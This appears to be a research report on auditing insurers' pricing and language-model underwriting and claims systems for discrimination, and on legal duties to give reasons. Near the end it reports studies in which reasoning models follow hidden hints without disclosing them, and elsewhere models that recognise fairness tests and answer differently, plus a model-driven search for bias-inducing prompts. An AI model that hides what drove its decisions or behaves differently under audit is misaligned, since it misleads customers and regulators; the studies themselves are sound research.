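The count of 34 is weaker evidence of proxy discrimination than it looks. In a regression, the coefficient shift equals the price gap for minority areas multiplied by a number that describes how minority areas and claim costs overlap. That number depends only on the zip codes, so it is nearly the same for every insurer. For each of the six insurers whose results the paper details, the shift is about 0.09 times the gap. The coefficient-shift test therefore largely repeats the parity test on a smaller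 scale. The variable it examined, the state's average of claim costs, also isn't necessarily one these insurers used to set prices.

The 10% threshold also distorts the results because it compares the shift with the weight the insurer puts on claim costs. USAA Casualty exceeded the threshold with a price gap of $35 a year, while Metropolitan Group did not, despite a gap of $120.

Huang and Hooker present the results to illustrate their method, not to judge any insurer. The data describe neighbourhoods rather than individual customers, and the minority indicator comes from census figures. Two controls can't capture every approved rating factor, so legitimate differences may explain part of the gaps. The claim costs date from 2012 to 2014 and are averaged across all insurers. The insurance industry disputed ProPublica's original analysis, arguing that such an average doesn't represent each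 insurer's own risk.

### Making the insurer show that a gap is small

A significance test assumes there is no gap and looks for evidence against that assumption. A small insurer can pass despite a real gap because it has too few customers for the test to detect it, and a very large insurer can fail over a trivial difference. Colorado's draft addresses the problem for large insurers by adding the 5% thresholds, but a small insurer that finds no significant difference can still stop testing.

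Equivalence testing reverses the usual starting assumption. The auditor sets a tolerance, then assumes that the gap is at least that large until the data show otherwise. Drug regulators use this method to check that two versions of a medicine have nearly the same effect. The auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the gap, and compares it with the tolerance. The insurer passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval crosses the boundary, the verdict is "insufficient information", and the auditor has to collect more data or follow a procedure agreed in advance.

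The invented cases below use a 5% tolerance for premiums.

| Measured gap | 90% interval | Colorado's draft | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% to 1.5% | Stop: significant but under 5% | Pass |
| 4% | 2% to 6% | Stop: significant but under 5% | Insufficient information |
| 8% | −2% to 18% | Stop: not significant | Insufficient information |
| 9% | 7% to 11% | Test each variable | Fail |

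The choice of tolerance can affect a test's result more than the choice of statistical method. Huang and Hooker's test required each Illinois insurer to have both a price gap of no more than $18.51 (5% of the average premium) and a price ratio between 0.80 and 1.25, a range that comes from employment discrimination law. All 34 insurers failed the dollar limit. Under the ratio limit alone, the published intervals would have given 9 fails, 8 verdicts of insufficient information and 17 passes, including one for an insurer that charged 20% more in minority areas.

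The test also needs more data as the true gap approaches the tolerance. With a 5% tolerance, confirming that a true gap of 4% is acceptable takes about four times as many observations as for a gap of 3%. A car insurer can generate as many quotes as an auditor wants, but a small life insurer might not have enough real applicants to ever pass.

Huang and Hooker also want the auditor to choose the controls, tolerances and sample before seeing any data, because someone who can choose them afterwards can often find a combination that lets the system pass. They advise recording the model version with each price and submitting all the quote requests within a short period, so that the insurer is less likely to update its model partway through.

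### When the system is a language model

The parity test carries over best to language models because it needs only outcomes, groups and legitimate factors. An auditor can compare approvals or payments without knowing how the model read the files. But the result for one customer may now differ between runs, for example if the model reads the same inspection report twice and gives two different ages for the roof. The sandwich estimator can still handle this randomness, but the auditor would need to run each file several times to separate it from differences between customers. Even if the average gap is zero, the model may treat one group less consistently, so the auditor should compare how much results vary as well as their averages.

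Holding the legitimate factors constant is harder if the model supplied them. Suppose it overstates the age of roofs more often when it reads the kind of inspection report that is common in minority neighbourhoods. An auditor who controls for the model's roof ages will find that people with the same recorded roof age pay the same price, and will miss the disparity that the errors cause. The life insurers' proposal to hold a model's output constant would hide such errors in the same way. The auditor therefore needs roof ages that a person has checked, at least for a sample of files.

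The coefficient-shift test works least well on text, because it needs a named variable with a coefficient, and a paragraph in a medical record has neither. The auditor could test the fields that the model extracts, but would miss anything the model took from the text without recording it in a field. The auditor could also test the numbers in an embedding, but information about race may be spread so thinly over hundreds of them that no single coefficient shifts much. Huang and Hooker describe an alternative from the actuarial literature, which is to train a separate model to predict the protected trait from the insurer's inputs. If that model succeeds, the inputs could serve as a proxy for the trait, but this doesn't show that the insurer's system used them that way.

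Test cases are also harder to design for a language model. An auditor testing a formula can change the zip code and leave everything else alone. In a claim file, the address may also appear in a letterhead, a police report and a photograph, and rewriting a statement may change its tone as well as its content. Audits of language models usually change a name or writing style instead, as the next section describes. Recording the model's version may not be enough either, since a model can change under the same name, as one did between March and April 2026 in the tests described earlier.

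Colorado's draft might not cover many of these systems. It applies only when an insurer uses external consumer data, which excludes medical and other information from the application, including "digitized or other electronic forms" of it. A language model that reads only application forms and the medical information supplied with them would apparently need no test, however it treated different groups. The draft covers underwriting but not claims. Connecticut has proposed ongoing testing of AI in both, according to *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026).

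## Do language models discriminate when they read applications and claims?

Language models can discriminate, but recent audits usually find small or undetectable differences when researchers change only the name, race or sex in a file. Differences are more common with older models and certain prompts. Only one large public audit of insurance claim decisions covers several models and prompts, and it tests gender. Nobody appears to have published a similar audit for race, so most of the evidence on race comes from mortgage lending, hiring, charitable aid and medicine.

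### What a file reveals without a race field

Deleting the race field from an application does little to prevent discrimination, because a name and address can also indicate race. A language model that reads free text receives further clues, including the names of schools and churches, diagnoses such as sickle-cell disease (which in the United States mostly affects Black people), and the person's writing style.

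Writing style alone can change a model's answers. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, report that models can increasingly infer who wrote a text from a few word choices. The models they tested applied different standards of care to people of different ethnicities who described the same symptoms, and recommended lower salaries for non-white job applicants. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, describes earlier research in which models expressed positive views of African Americans when asked directly, but made highly negative associations when only the dialect of a text signalled race.

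The doctor's wording in medical records can also introduce bias. A note that a patient "claims" to be in pain sounds more doubtful than one that the patient "reports" pain. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite an emergency-care audit in which a single stigmatising sentence pushed models towards less aggressive treatment. If doctors write such sentences more often about one group, a health insurer's model could deny people in that group more often, even without any information about race.

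A claimant's fluency could have a similar effect. Two drivers might report the same door damage, one in a precise account and the other, writing in a second language, in three short sentences with a confused date. A model may treat the second account as less credible.

An insurer could also strip out names, addresses and schools. But it needs the diagnosis to decide a health claim, and rewriting a claimant's statement in standard English would alter the evidence. Young and Matthews also cite research on nine open-weight models (ones anyone can run because their makers publish the parameters), which found that the prose of CVs still contained signs of identity after identifying details were removed. Even if a model can infer race, its decisions may not depend on it, so researchers have to test the decisions.

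### How a paired audit works

In a paired audit, researchers copy a file, change one detail and compare the results. The method comes from labour economics. Young and Matthews describe how researchers sent employers identical CVs under different names and found that those with white-sounding names got more callbacks. Because the copies are otherwise identical, the auditor does not have to choose which risk factors to hold constant, as they would in a regression test of prices.

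Language models complicate the comparison because two runs on the same file can give different answers. *Instability Floors* (Young and Matthews, 2026) measured this in medical agents. One agent chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated runs, with rates ranging from 2.2% for intensive care decisions to 17.9% for controlled drug decisions. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. An auditor who finds that swapping a name changes 10% of decisions therefore needs to know how many would have changed without the swap.

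### Car claims and gender

In *Beyond the Binary*, Huang, Shamim and colleagues (2026) gave six models 1,388 car insurance claims, each with an accident photograph, the car's value and the coverage limits. The models had to judge the damage, decide whether the claim was eligible and state an amount to pay. The researchers set the claimant's gender to male, female, non-binary or not specified, and independently included or left out the claimant's name and a short written account of the accident. This produced 16 versions of each claim and 133,248 evaluations across the six models.

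When the models had both the name and the account, none of them treated men and women differently by a statistically significant amount. Across all versions and outcomes, 9 of 432 comparisons were significant after a correction for the number of tests. Without a correction, chance alone would produce about 22. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, accounted for seven of the nine, all in the amount paid:

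| What GPT-4o received besides the photograph, car details and gender | Significant differences in average payment |
|---|---|
| Name and account | Not specified above female by $157, above non-binary by $142 |
| Name only | Not specified above female by $288, above non-binary by $242, above male by $147; male above female by $128 |
| Account only | Non-binary above male by $236 |
| Neither | None |

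GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had one significant difference each. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had none.

Part of GPT-4o's pattern may come from the names. The researchers used one name for each category (James, Mary, Alex and Taylor), so a model that favoured "Taylor" would appear to favour people who had not specified a gender. The names can't explain the $236 gap, which arose when no name was given. Huang and colleagues estimate that such gaps could shift $200,000 to $950,000 a year at an insurer with 165,000 claims, if 1% to 2% of claimants left their gender unspecified.

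The audit did not test the effect of how a claimant writes. GPT-4o wrote each account from the photograph and the car's details, and every version of a claim used the same account, which gave no sign of who the claimant was. The makers have since released newer versions of the tested models. An earlier study, *AI-Based Claims Handling* (Winder, Hommel and Hildebrand, 2025), assessed both accuracy and bias, but according to Huang and colleagues it compared only men and women and used a single prompt.

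The closest thing to a test for racial bias in insurance comes from pricing. In *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models*, Blier-Wong and Kusmenko (2026) predicted claims by feeding embeddings of written policyholder descriptions into an ordinary generalised linear model. They then added a line to the descriptions of 100,000 French motor policies. Adding "Race: White" raised predicted claims by 14.6% on average, and "Race: Black" raised them by 12.8%. But "Favourite colour: blue" raised them by 16.1%, and a line giving the policyholder's height raised them by 20.9%. The system was evidently reacting to any line that had not appeared in its training data. Without the control lines, the results could have been mistaken for evidence of racial bias.

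The reaction could still cause unequal prices. If an insurer's software added a line such as "Interpreter requested" to only some descriptions, those customers' predicted claims might rise for reasons unrelated to their driving.

### Equal approvals, with race still encoded inside the model

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, examined a model's internal workings as well as its decisions. They wrote 1,500 pairs of invented US mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair had the same income, credit score, loan and county, but one had a typically white name and the other a typically Black name. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 approved 27.27% of the white-name applications and 27.13% of the Black-name ones. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs. It approved only the white-name copy in 12 and only the Black-name copy in 10.

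A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers representing the text so far. At each layer, Tripathy and Buckmann calculated the average difference between the lists for the Black-name and white-name copies. The size of this difference grew from almost zero at the start to about 1,200 at the next-to-last layer, then dropped to about 8 at the last layer, just before the model answers. Even near its peak, the difference was about 1% of the size of the full list.

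The researchers then tested whether the difference could affect a decision by adding multiples of it to the lists while the model processed an application. For 32 approved white-name applications, adding 40 times the average difference in the middle layers turned almost all the approvals into denials. Adding ten times the difference from a late layer to a middle layer reversed all 32. The same experiment with pairs of names from one racial group had much weaker effects. Shifting denied Black-name applications in the white-name direction produced few approvals. In Qwen2.5, another open-weight model, the difference changed decisions mostly for Black-name applications, and in Llama 3.1 the method did not give reliable results.

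These results show that training suppressed the effect of race on the model's answer without removing the information about race. They do not show that the model treats applicants unfairly in ordinary use, because no real applicant's name affects the model ten or forty times as strongly as the average name does.

Changing the prompt can bring the effect back. Tripathy and Buckmann had a second language model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black-name applicants. None of the four instructions it found mentioned race. One was to favour applicants whose overall presentation, including name and region, resembled that of the most successful past borrowers. With that instruction, on applications not used in the search, the model approved 37.6% of applicants with white names and 10.0% of those with Black names. With another, which concerned professional pedigree and did not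 mention names, the rates were 15.6% and 7.8%. The weakest of the four produced a gap of less than two percentage points. An underwriting manager could write a similar instruction in good faith, for example by asking for applicants who resemble the company's long-standing customers.

### How the question changes the result

Lukk tested 14 models on requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on crowdfunding appeals. In one task the models divided $10,000 among several people. One version made the comparison between groups obvious by using appeals that were identical except for the names. Another disguised it by giving each name a different story, and Lukk rotated the names and stories so that over many prompts each group had each story equally often.

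| | Obvious comparison | Disguised comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with an equal split, race (median model) | 100% | 2% |
| Prompts with an equal split, gender (median model) | 100% | 28% |
| Average gap between white and other names | $36 | $121 |
| Average gap between men and women | $25 | $102 |

The drop in equal splits exaggerates the change, because people with different stories may deserve different amounts. The dollar gaps are the better measure, but Lukk averaged their sizes regardless of which group each model favoured. Random variation therefore raises the average, and amounts vary more when the stories differ. The $121 gap is 1.2% of the money. Even so, an auditor who used only obvious comparisons would have found almost nothing for most models.

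The task also affected which groups did better. When models rated people one at a time from 1 to 5, Black names scored 0.09 points higher than white names. When they ranked people side by side, Asian names came 0.07 places lower than white names, and Black names did about the same as white names.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal happens in hiring, lending and emergency triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and chose their main test in advance. The models rated files, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white names and other names was significant after correction. List order had the largest measured effect on rankings. First-listed candidates gained 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest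 difference between groups. The difference between these two effects could be due to chance, so position mattered about as much as group, and perhaps more.

Their results also help to explain the equal splits. The models always ranked files equal when they differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with only 2% for disguised requests. Equal rankings in an obvious comparison therefore can't show whether a model has no preference or has recognised the test.

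Insurers mostly decide claims one at a time, so the rating and yes-or-no results are the most relevant. List order would matter if a model ranked claims for fraud investigation or decided which adjuster's call came first.

Lukk's findings on the causes of hardship may matter more for claims than the gaps between groups. People whose hardship came from outside causes received $469 more on average than people who had caused their own, and people with a stigmatised cause such as drinking received $691 less than the self-caused group. A typical home policy pays for a kitchen fire even if the owner forgot a pan on the stove. A model that applied these judgments to claims could pay less for losses that the policy covers in full, and it would be making the distinction between misfortune and recklessness that lawmakers wanted in credit scoring.

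### Evidence from medicine

Health insurers' models read records written by clinicians, so medical audits test a similar task. Young and Matthews tested pain treatment, where doctors have long given Black and Hispanic patients less relief than white patients. They ran 17 models in 24 configurations on six cases of their own and 50 that clinicians had written for an earlier test. They presented each case with eight patient identities (four races and two sexes), either stating the identity or signalling it through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 differences in rated pain were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

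The results for opioids were less precise, and a smaller first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points between patients. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity, because the same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in between 6% and 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. A health insurer that switched models could therefore change decisions for every patient without treating any group differently.

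Other medical audits do report differences. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a demographic description to medical exam questions, and 1,097 of 5,400 answers changed (20.3%). The most stable model changed 16.0% of its answers. Some of these changes are probably noise, because medical agents in another study often changed their decisions when the prompt stayed the same, though the two studies used different models and tasks. If a model changes 10% of its answers when the question stays the same, the description could account for only about half of the 20.3%.

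*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a larger audit by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency cases. The recommendations differed by race, housing, income and sexual or gender identity without medical justification. But Young and Matthews cite a triage audit that compared models' priorities with patient outcomes. It found harmful changes in priority for people who were homeless, used drugs or had a psychiatric history, but none linked to race, language or insurance status.

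These social details are harder to deal with than a name. A history of homelessness can affect a patient's care, and insurance law generally does not treat it as a protected trait. If it is more common in one racial group, a model that penalizes people for it will produce a disparate impact that an audit based on swapping names would miss.

Prior authorization raises a further problem because groups can differ in medical need. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a vendor's account of testing its own product, argues against requiring equal approval rates because this could mistake a difference in need for bias. Anterior instead checks whether its system performs equally well for each group on real requests that human reviewers had already judged. However, if the reviewers were harsher towards one group, a system that copied them would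 still score equally well for every group. Huang and colleagues avoided using past claim decisions as the correct answer for this reason.

### Why audits from 2023 and 2024 often disagree with newer ones

Lukk lists eight earlier audits, published between 2023 and 2025. Two found that models favoured women and minorities, four found the opposite, and two found both. One audit that found an advantage for these groups, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), tested Claude 2.0 on questions about many kinds of decision, including insurance. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) found that, across 42 prompt templates, models including GPT-4 gave worse advice about people with names common among minorities and women. The advice was worst for names associated with Black women.

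Bowen, Stein and colleagues tested language models on real mortgage applications, changing only the applicant's race and credit score (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, 2024). The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, especially when credit scores were low. According to a version of the abstract posted by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, the gaps appeared in several generations of models from three leading firms.

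Newer models are part of the explanation. Older and newer models have rarely been tested on the same material, but both were given the clinician-written pain cases. GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different treatment by race and gender, while Young and Matthews detected no such differences in the models they tested. GPT-2 and GPT-3 came before developers routinely trained models on human feedback. In the car claims, GPT-4o showed seven significant differences and GPT-5 showed one, although Huang and colleagues did not test whether that drop was itself significant.

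The methods changed too. Early audits often used one form of question and seldom measured how much answers varied between identical runs. Some newer ones correct for making dozens of comparisons, which removes chance findings but can also hide small real ones. Current models may also do better partly because they recognise the test, so an audit that mentions race openly could overstate the improvement. Nobody has worked out how much of the apparent improvement each of these explains. Bowen and colleagues and Tripathy and Buckmann, for example, both studied mortgages but used different models, applications and ways of varying race.

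A finding of no difference also has a margin of error. By the usual formula for paired yes-or-no results, Tripathy and Buckmann's figures are consistent with a true gap of up to about 0.75 percentage points in favour of white names or 0.5 in favour of Black names. At an insurer with 100,000 Black applicants, a half-point gap in favour of white names would mean 500 more refusals. In lending and triage, Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking test was too imprecise to rule out penalties as large as those Lukk found.

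In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, genders and politics in everyday situations. They discarded or rewrote scenarios that showed no gap between groups, and kept 506 in which the model's choices differed. The results show that such cases exist, but the researchers caution that they don't show how common such cases are.

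### From a biased summary to a neutral rule

In most audits, the model makes a decision from a tidy profile. Insurers more often use models to summarise files or extract facts from them, and a person or a fixed rule then decides.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care*, had several models summarise the care records of 617 older people from a London council, along with a copy of each record with the gender swapped. Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma played down women's physical and mental problems compared with men's, and that terms for serious health concerns appeared significantly more often in the summaries about men. English councils already use language models to support social workers.

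The same fault could change an insurance payment even if the payment rule is unbiased. Suppose a long-term care policy pays for home care if the claimant needs help with at least two daily activities. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men each need help with exactly two, and the model's summary leaves one out for 5% of the women and 2% of the men, the insurer would wrongly deny 50 women and 20 men. As with the misread roof ages in the previous section, an auditor who controls for the recorded needs will miss the difference.

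An adjuster who read only the summary would not notice the omission either. Rickman's study measured the wording of summaries, not the care people later received, so the size of the effect on decisions is unknown. An insurer could measure it by swapping the gender in a sample of its own files, summarizing both versions, applying the rule to each summary, and counting how many payments change.

### Which remedies researchers have measured

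The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be fair. In Bowen and colleagues' mortgage study, an instruction to make unbiased decisions eliminated the racial gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. But Tripathy and Buckmann opened a large gap through the prompt, so a fairness instruction may not work if another line in the prompt asks the model to look for customers who fit a familiar profile.

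Salinas and colleagues found that giving the model a relevant number to anchor its answer could counteract the bias, while adding descriptive detail had inconsistent effects and sometimes widened the gaps. A claims system could give the model an independent repair estimate before it proposes a payment. This would help less with judgments that have no obvious numerical anchor, such as whether a claimant's account is believable.

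Removing identifying details from the car claims had mixed results. When the researchers left out the name, GPT-4o no longer favoured claimants with an unspecified gender, but it favoured non-binary claimants instead. When they left out both the name and the written account, no significant gap remained, although the model still received the gender. An insurer that removed names without retesting could replace one gap with another.

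In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) had a model reason through the same case many times. A small second model, trained to recognise stereotyped reasoning, scored each step for fairness. The final answer was a vote in which the fairer chains of reasoning counted for more. In predicting whether defendants would reoffend, this method cut the gap in false alarms between African American and white defendants by 25% to 75% and kept accuracy the same. It also narrowed gender gaps in screening job candidates by more than 20%.

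The scoring model learned from another language model's labels. Those labels matched human judgments on 75% of a sample, while agreement between the humans was 88%. The method can act only on bias that appears in the written reasoning, so a model that paid Mary less than Taylor but cited only the dent in the photograph would probably score well.

Nobody has shown that any of these remedies works for race in insurance files. Huang and colleagues have direct evidence from claims only for choosing a different model, since three of their six models had no significant gender gap under any prompt. They advise insurers to repeat the audit whenever the model, the prompt or the fields in the claim form change.

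## What reasons must an insurer give, and can a language model supply them?

US insurers must tell customers when a credit report has raised their price, give specific reasons for many refusals of cover, and explain claim denials by citing the policy and the facts. A language model can quickly write a letter that appears to meet these requirements, but the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the decision. In experiments since 2025, models have often left out what influenced their answers, though these experiments used exam questions, credit decisions and public benefits rather than insurance files. An insurer can give reasons that a customer can check if the model only extracts facts from the file and a written rule determines the decision, but this does not work for judgments such as medical necessity.

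### A notice that need not give reasons

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an insurer to send an adverse action notice when it refuses or cancels cover, charges more or offers worse terms because of a consumer report, such as a credit report. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports*, the notice must name the agency that supplied the report and tell the customer that they can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. It must also state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it. These requirements do not oblige the insurer to give its own reasons.

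An insurer that relied on a credit score must also disclose the score and certain details about it. But the Act defines a credit score as a number that lenders use to predict credit behaviour such as default. A credit-based insurance score predicts claims, so it may fall outside the definition. Lenders have a stricter duty, because they must list the "principal reasons" for refusing a loan, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) explain in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

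The Supreme Court decided in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) which insurance customers must get the notice. According to the opinion on FindLaw, GEICO worked out where it would have placed each applicant using a "neutral" score that ignored credit history, and sent a notice only if that score would have led to a cheaper price tier or subsidiary. Safeco sent new customers no notices because it thought a first price could not be an "increase".

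The Court rejected Safeco's reading, so a first price can require a notice. It also held that a higher price is "based on" a credit report only if the customer would not have paid it without the report. For new customers, it accepted GEICO's method of comparing the price with the neutral one, not with the best one on offer. At renewal, the insurer compares the new price with the previous one.

Suppose a driver would pay $600 with a neutral credit-based score and $480 with the best one. If her score sets her price at $560, the insurer doesn't have to notify her, even if a mistake in her credit file is the only reason she doesn't pay $480. If her score sets her price at $650, the insurer must notify her when she first buys the policy but not when she renews at the same price.

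The Court admitted that some customers would overlook errors this way, but it preferred that to notifying everyone who didn't get the best rate, because people would treat the notices like junk mail. Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Ginsburg, objected that companies may choose their own neutral score and could set it so low that most customers never learn that their credit is costing them money.

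The customers had sued under a part of the Act that allows $100 to $1,000 each for a wilful violation, even without proof of harm. The Court held that "wilful" includes reckless violations. Safeco was not liable because its mistaken reading had some basis in the text and neither the appeals courts nor the FTC had given authoritative guidance against it. Customers can rarely sue this way now, because most courts read a 2003 amendment as ending private lawsuits over missing notices and leaving enforcement to government agencies.

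The Court's test depends on what the price would have been without the credit report. An insurer that uses an ordinary formula can calculate the price with and without it. If a language model reads the report with the rest of the application and proposes a price class, the insurer has to run the model several times with the report and several times without it, because the output varies. Without this comparison, the insurer can't know which customers should get a notice.

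### Reasons for refusing cover

State law can require more than the federal notice. Under the California Insurance Code, an insurer must give its specific reasons in writing when it declines, cancels or does not renew most personal home and car policies or an individual life, health or disability policy. For other adverse underwriting decisions, it may instead tell customers that they can ask for the reasons, and it must answer a request within 21 business days. Customers who ask can also get the information behind the reasons and the names of the institutions that supplied it, with an exception for suspected fraud.

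An insurer can easily meet this duty if it refused cover because an inspector found a failing roof, but it would struggle if the refusal came from a combination of numbers in an embedding, since nobody can state in plain words what those numbers mean.

New York's Department of Financial Services addressed AI directly in Circular Letter No. 7 (July 2024), which covers underwriting and pricing but not claims. The reasons for an adverse decision should detail all the information the insurer relied on, according to Foley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues New Guidance* (2024). According to Hinshaw's *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence*, insurers should tell a customer whether they use AI in underwriting or pricing, whether they use data about the customer from outside vendors, and that the customer may ask which specific data led to the decision.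 Omitting these disclosures may be an unfair trade practice. An insurer that can't underwrite an applicant using AI or external data has 15 days to explain why, according to Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024).

Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024) explains that the New York Department of Financial Services uses circular letters to show how it interprets existing law, so the new letter does not change the law. It also notes that a 2019 letter covered only life insurers' use of external data.

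An insurer that uses twelve rating factors can easily list all the information it relied on. If it uses a language model to read a 400-page medical file, it knows which pages it supplied but not which ones affected the result. Listing the whole file would be accurate but would not help the applicant.

Under Colorado's governance rule for life, car and health insurers, an insurer that uses external consumer data in an adverse decision must give the customer the "information necessary to take meaningful action" (Colorado Division of Insurance, *Governance and Risk Management Framework Requirements*). This standard concerns what the customer can do with the answer, so a list of 400 pages would probably not meet it.

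### Reasons for denying a claim

Separate rules govern claim denials, whether a person or a program makes the decision. The Virginia Administrative Code's *Claims settlement standards applicable to all insurers* requires a reasonable written explanation that refers to the specific policy provision, condition or exclusion, if there is one. The insurer must keep a copy of the denial in the claim file.

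California requires more. *Know the Regs to Use the Regs*, a post on the law firm blog Property Insurance Coverage Law, quotes the state's regulation. An insurer has 40 days after proof of a claim to accept or deny it, unless it explains in writing why it needs longer. A denial must list "all bases" for the decision and the factual and legal grounds the insurer then knows for each. If the insurer relies on an exclusion, it must explain how the exclusion applies to the claim. It also may not deny a claim based on a phone call unless the claim file documents the call. In 2012 the state's regulator reminded health insurers that their denials must also name the policy provision and the factual or legal basis (California Department of Insurance, *Requirement for Insurers to Specify Policy or Contract Provisions*, 2012).

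If a language model denied a claim partly because the claimant wrote in broken English, the insurer might honestly not know it. The regulation's wording about what the insurer knows doesn't settle whether the insurer would still have met its duty to give reasons. The insurer could argue that it had listed every basis within its knowledge. A regulator could reply that an insurer that doesn't know why it denied a claim can't have investigated it thoroughly, as the same regulation requires.

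### The European right to an explanation

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The main ruling on what this right requires is the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, which concerned credit, not insurance.

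A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. The assessor, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and gave her a score that showed very good credit. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this account did not match the facts, since the real profile had led to the refusal.

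The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company can't avoid the duty by pointing out how complex its system is. The Court suggested that it could be enough to explain how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand which data the company used and how.

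Companies can still protect trade secrets, but they cannot simply refuse to explain. If an insurer believes that an explanation would reveal a secret or another person's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court held that EU law does not allow an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret. A claimant might therefore never see the details, but an independent body could check that the explanation is true.

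The right has a large gap for insurance. An insurer whose adjusters approve every denial can argue that the software did not decide alone, even if the adjusters rarely disagree with it. US claims rules do not have this gap because they require reasons for every denial, but none of the US rules above gives customers a right to an explanation of how the software worked.

### Plausible and faithful reasons

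An explanation can be plausible (convincing to a reader) without being faithful (matching what actually produced the decision). Human adjusters can also give convincing reasons that aren't their real ones, but a lawyer can question an adjuster under oath. A model asked again to justify a decision may simply produce another plausible explanation.

An explanation can be faithful to a model's decision and still seem implausible. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) studied loan denials in which a statistical model made the decision and a language model explained it using SHAP values, which show how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. In one letter, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told an applicant that a long loan term was the main reason for the denial but that a credit history labelled "critical" had counted in the applicant's favour. The second claim seems mistaken, but the letter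 matched the SHAP values on every measure the researchers used. The "critical" history counted in the applicant's favour because over 40% of approved borrowers had the same history.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), an audit of credit explanations, warns that an invented reason can persuade readers more than the correct one, because language models write fluently whether or not the input supports what they write.

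Testing for faithfulness is also harder than it sounds, because reasonable tests can disagree. Shanklin and her or his colleagues compare several of them.

Sufficiency measures whether the stated reason alone would produce the decision, and comprehensiveness measures whether removing that reason would change it.

Suppose a plumber's report and a photograph in a water claim both show old stains. The model's probability of denying the claim is 95% with both documents, 90% with either one alone and 20% with neither. The denial letter gives the plumber's report as the reason. This reason scores well on sufficiency, because the report alone keeps the probability within 5 points of the original. It scores badly on comprehensiveness, because removing the report lowers the probability by only 5 points. The Supreme Court's test in *Safeco* resembles comprehensiveness, so under that test neither document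 would be a necessary condition of the denial.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single test is correct everywhere and that the choice has to fit the purpose of the explanation. They examined a US bank's proposed method for credit denial notices, which chooses the reasons to list by ranking their average contributions to the score. The rules on such notices supported some of the method's choices but did not settle others. For the water claim, a California insurer's duty to list "all bases" suggests that the letter should mention both documents.

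### What reasoning models leave out

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer, and an insurer might hope to use those steps as a record of its reasons. To test whether the steps reflect what influenced the answer, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

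In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that models followed biased prompts without mentioning them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that when models followed a hint in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on how a model was trained than on its size.

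These rates describe the model's reasoning, which customers would not see. A denial letter is closer to the final answer, which discloses much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared reasoning with final answers in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the model.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.3% |
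| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

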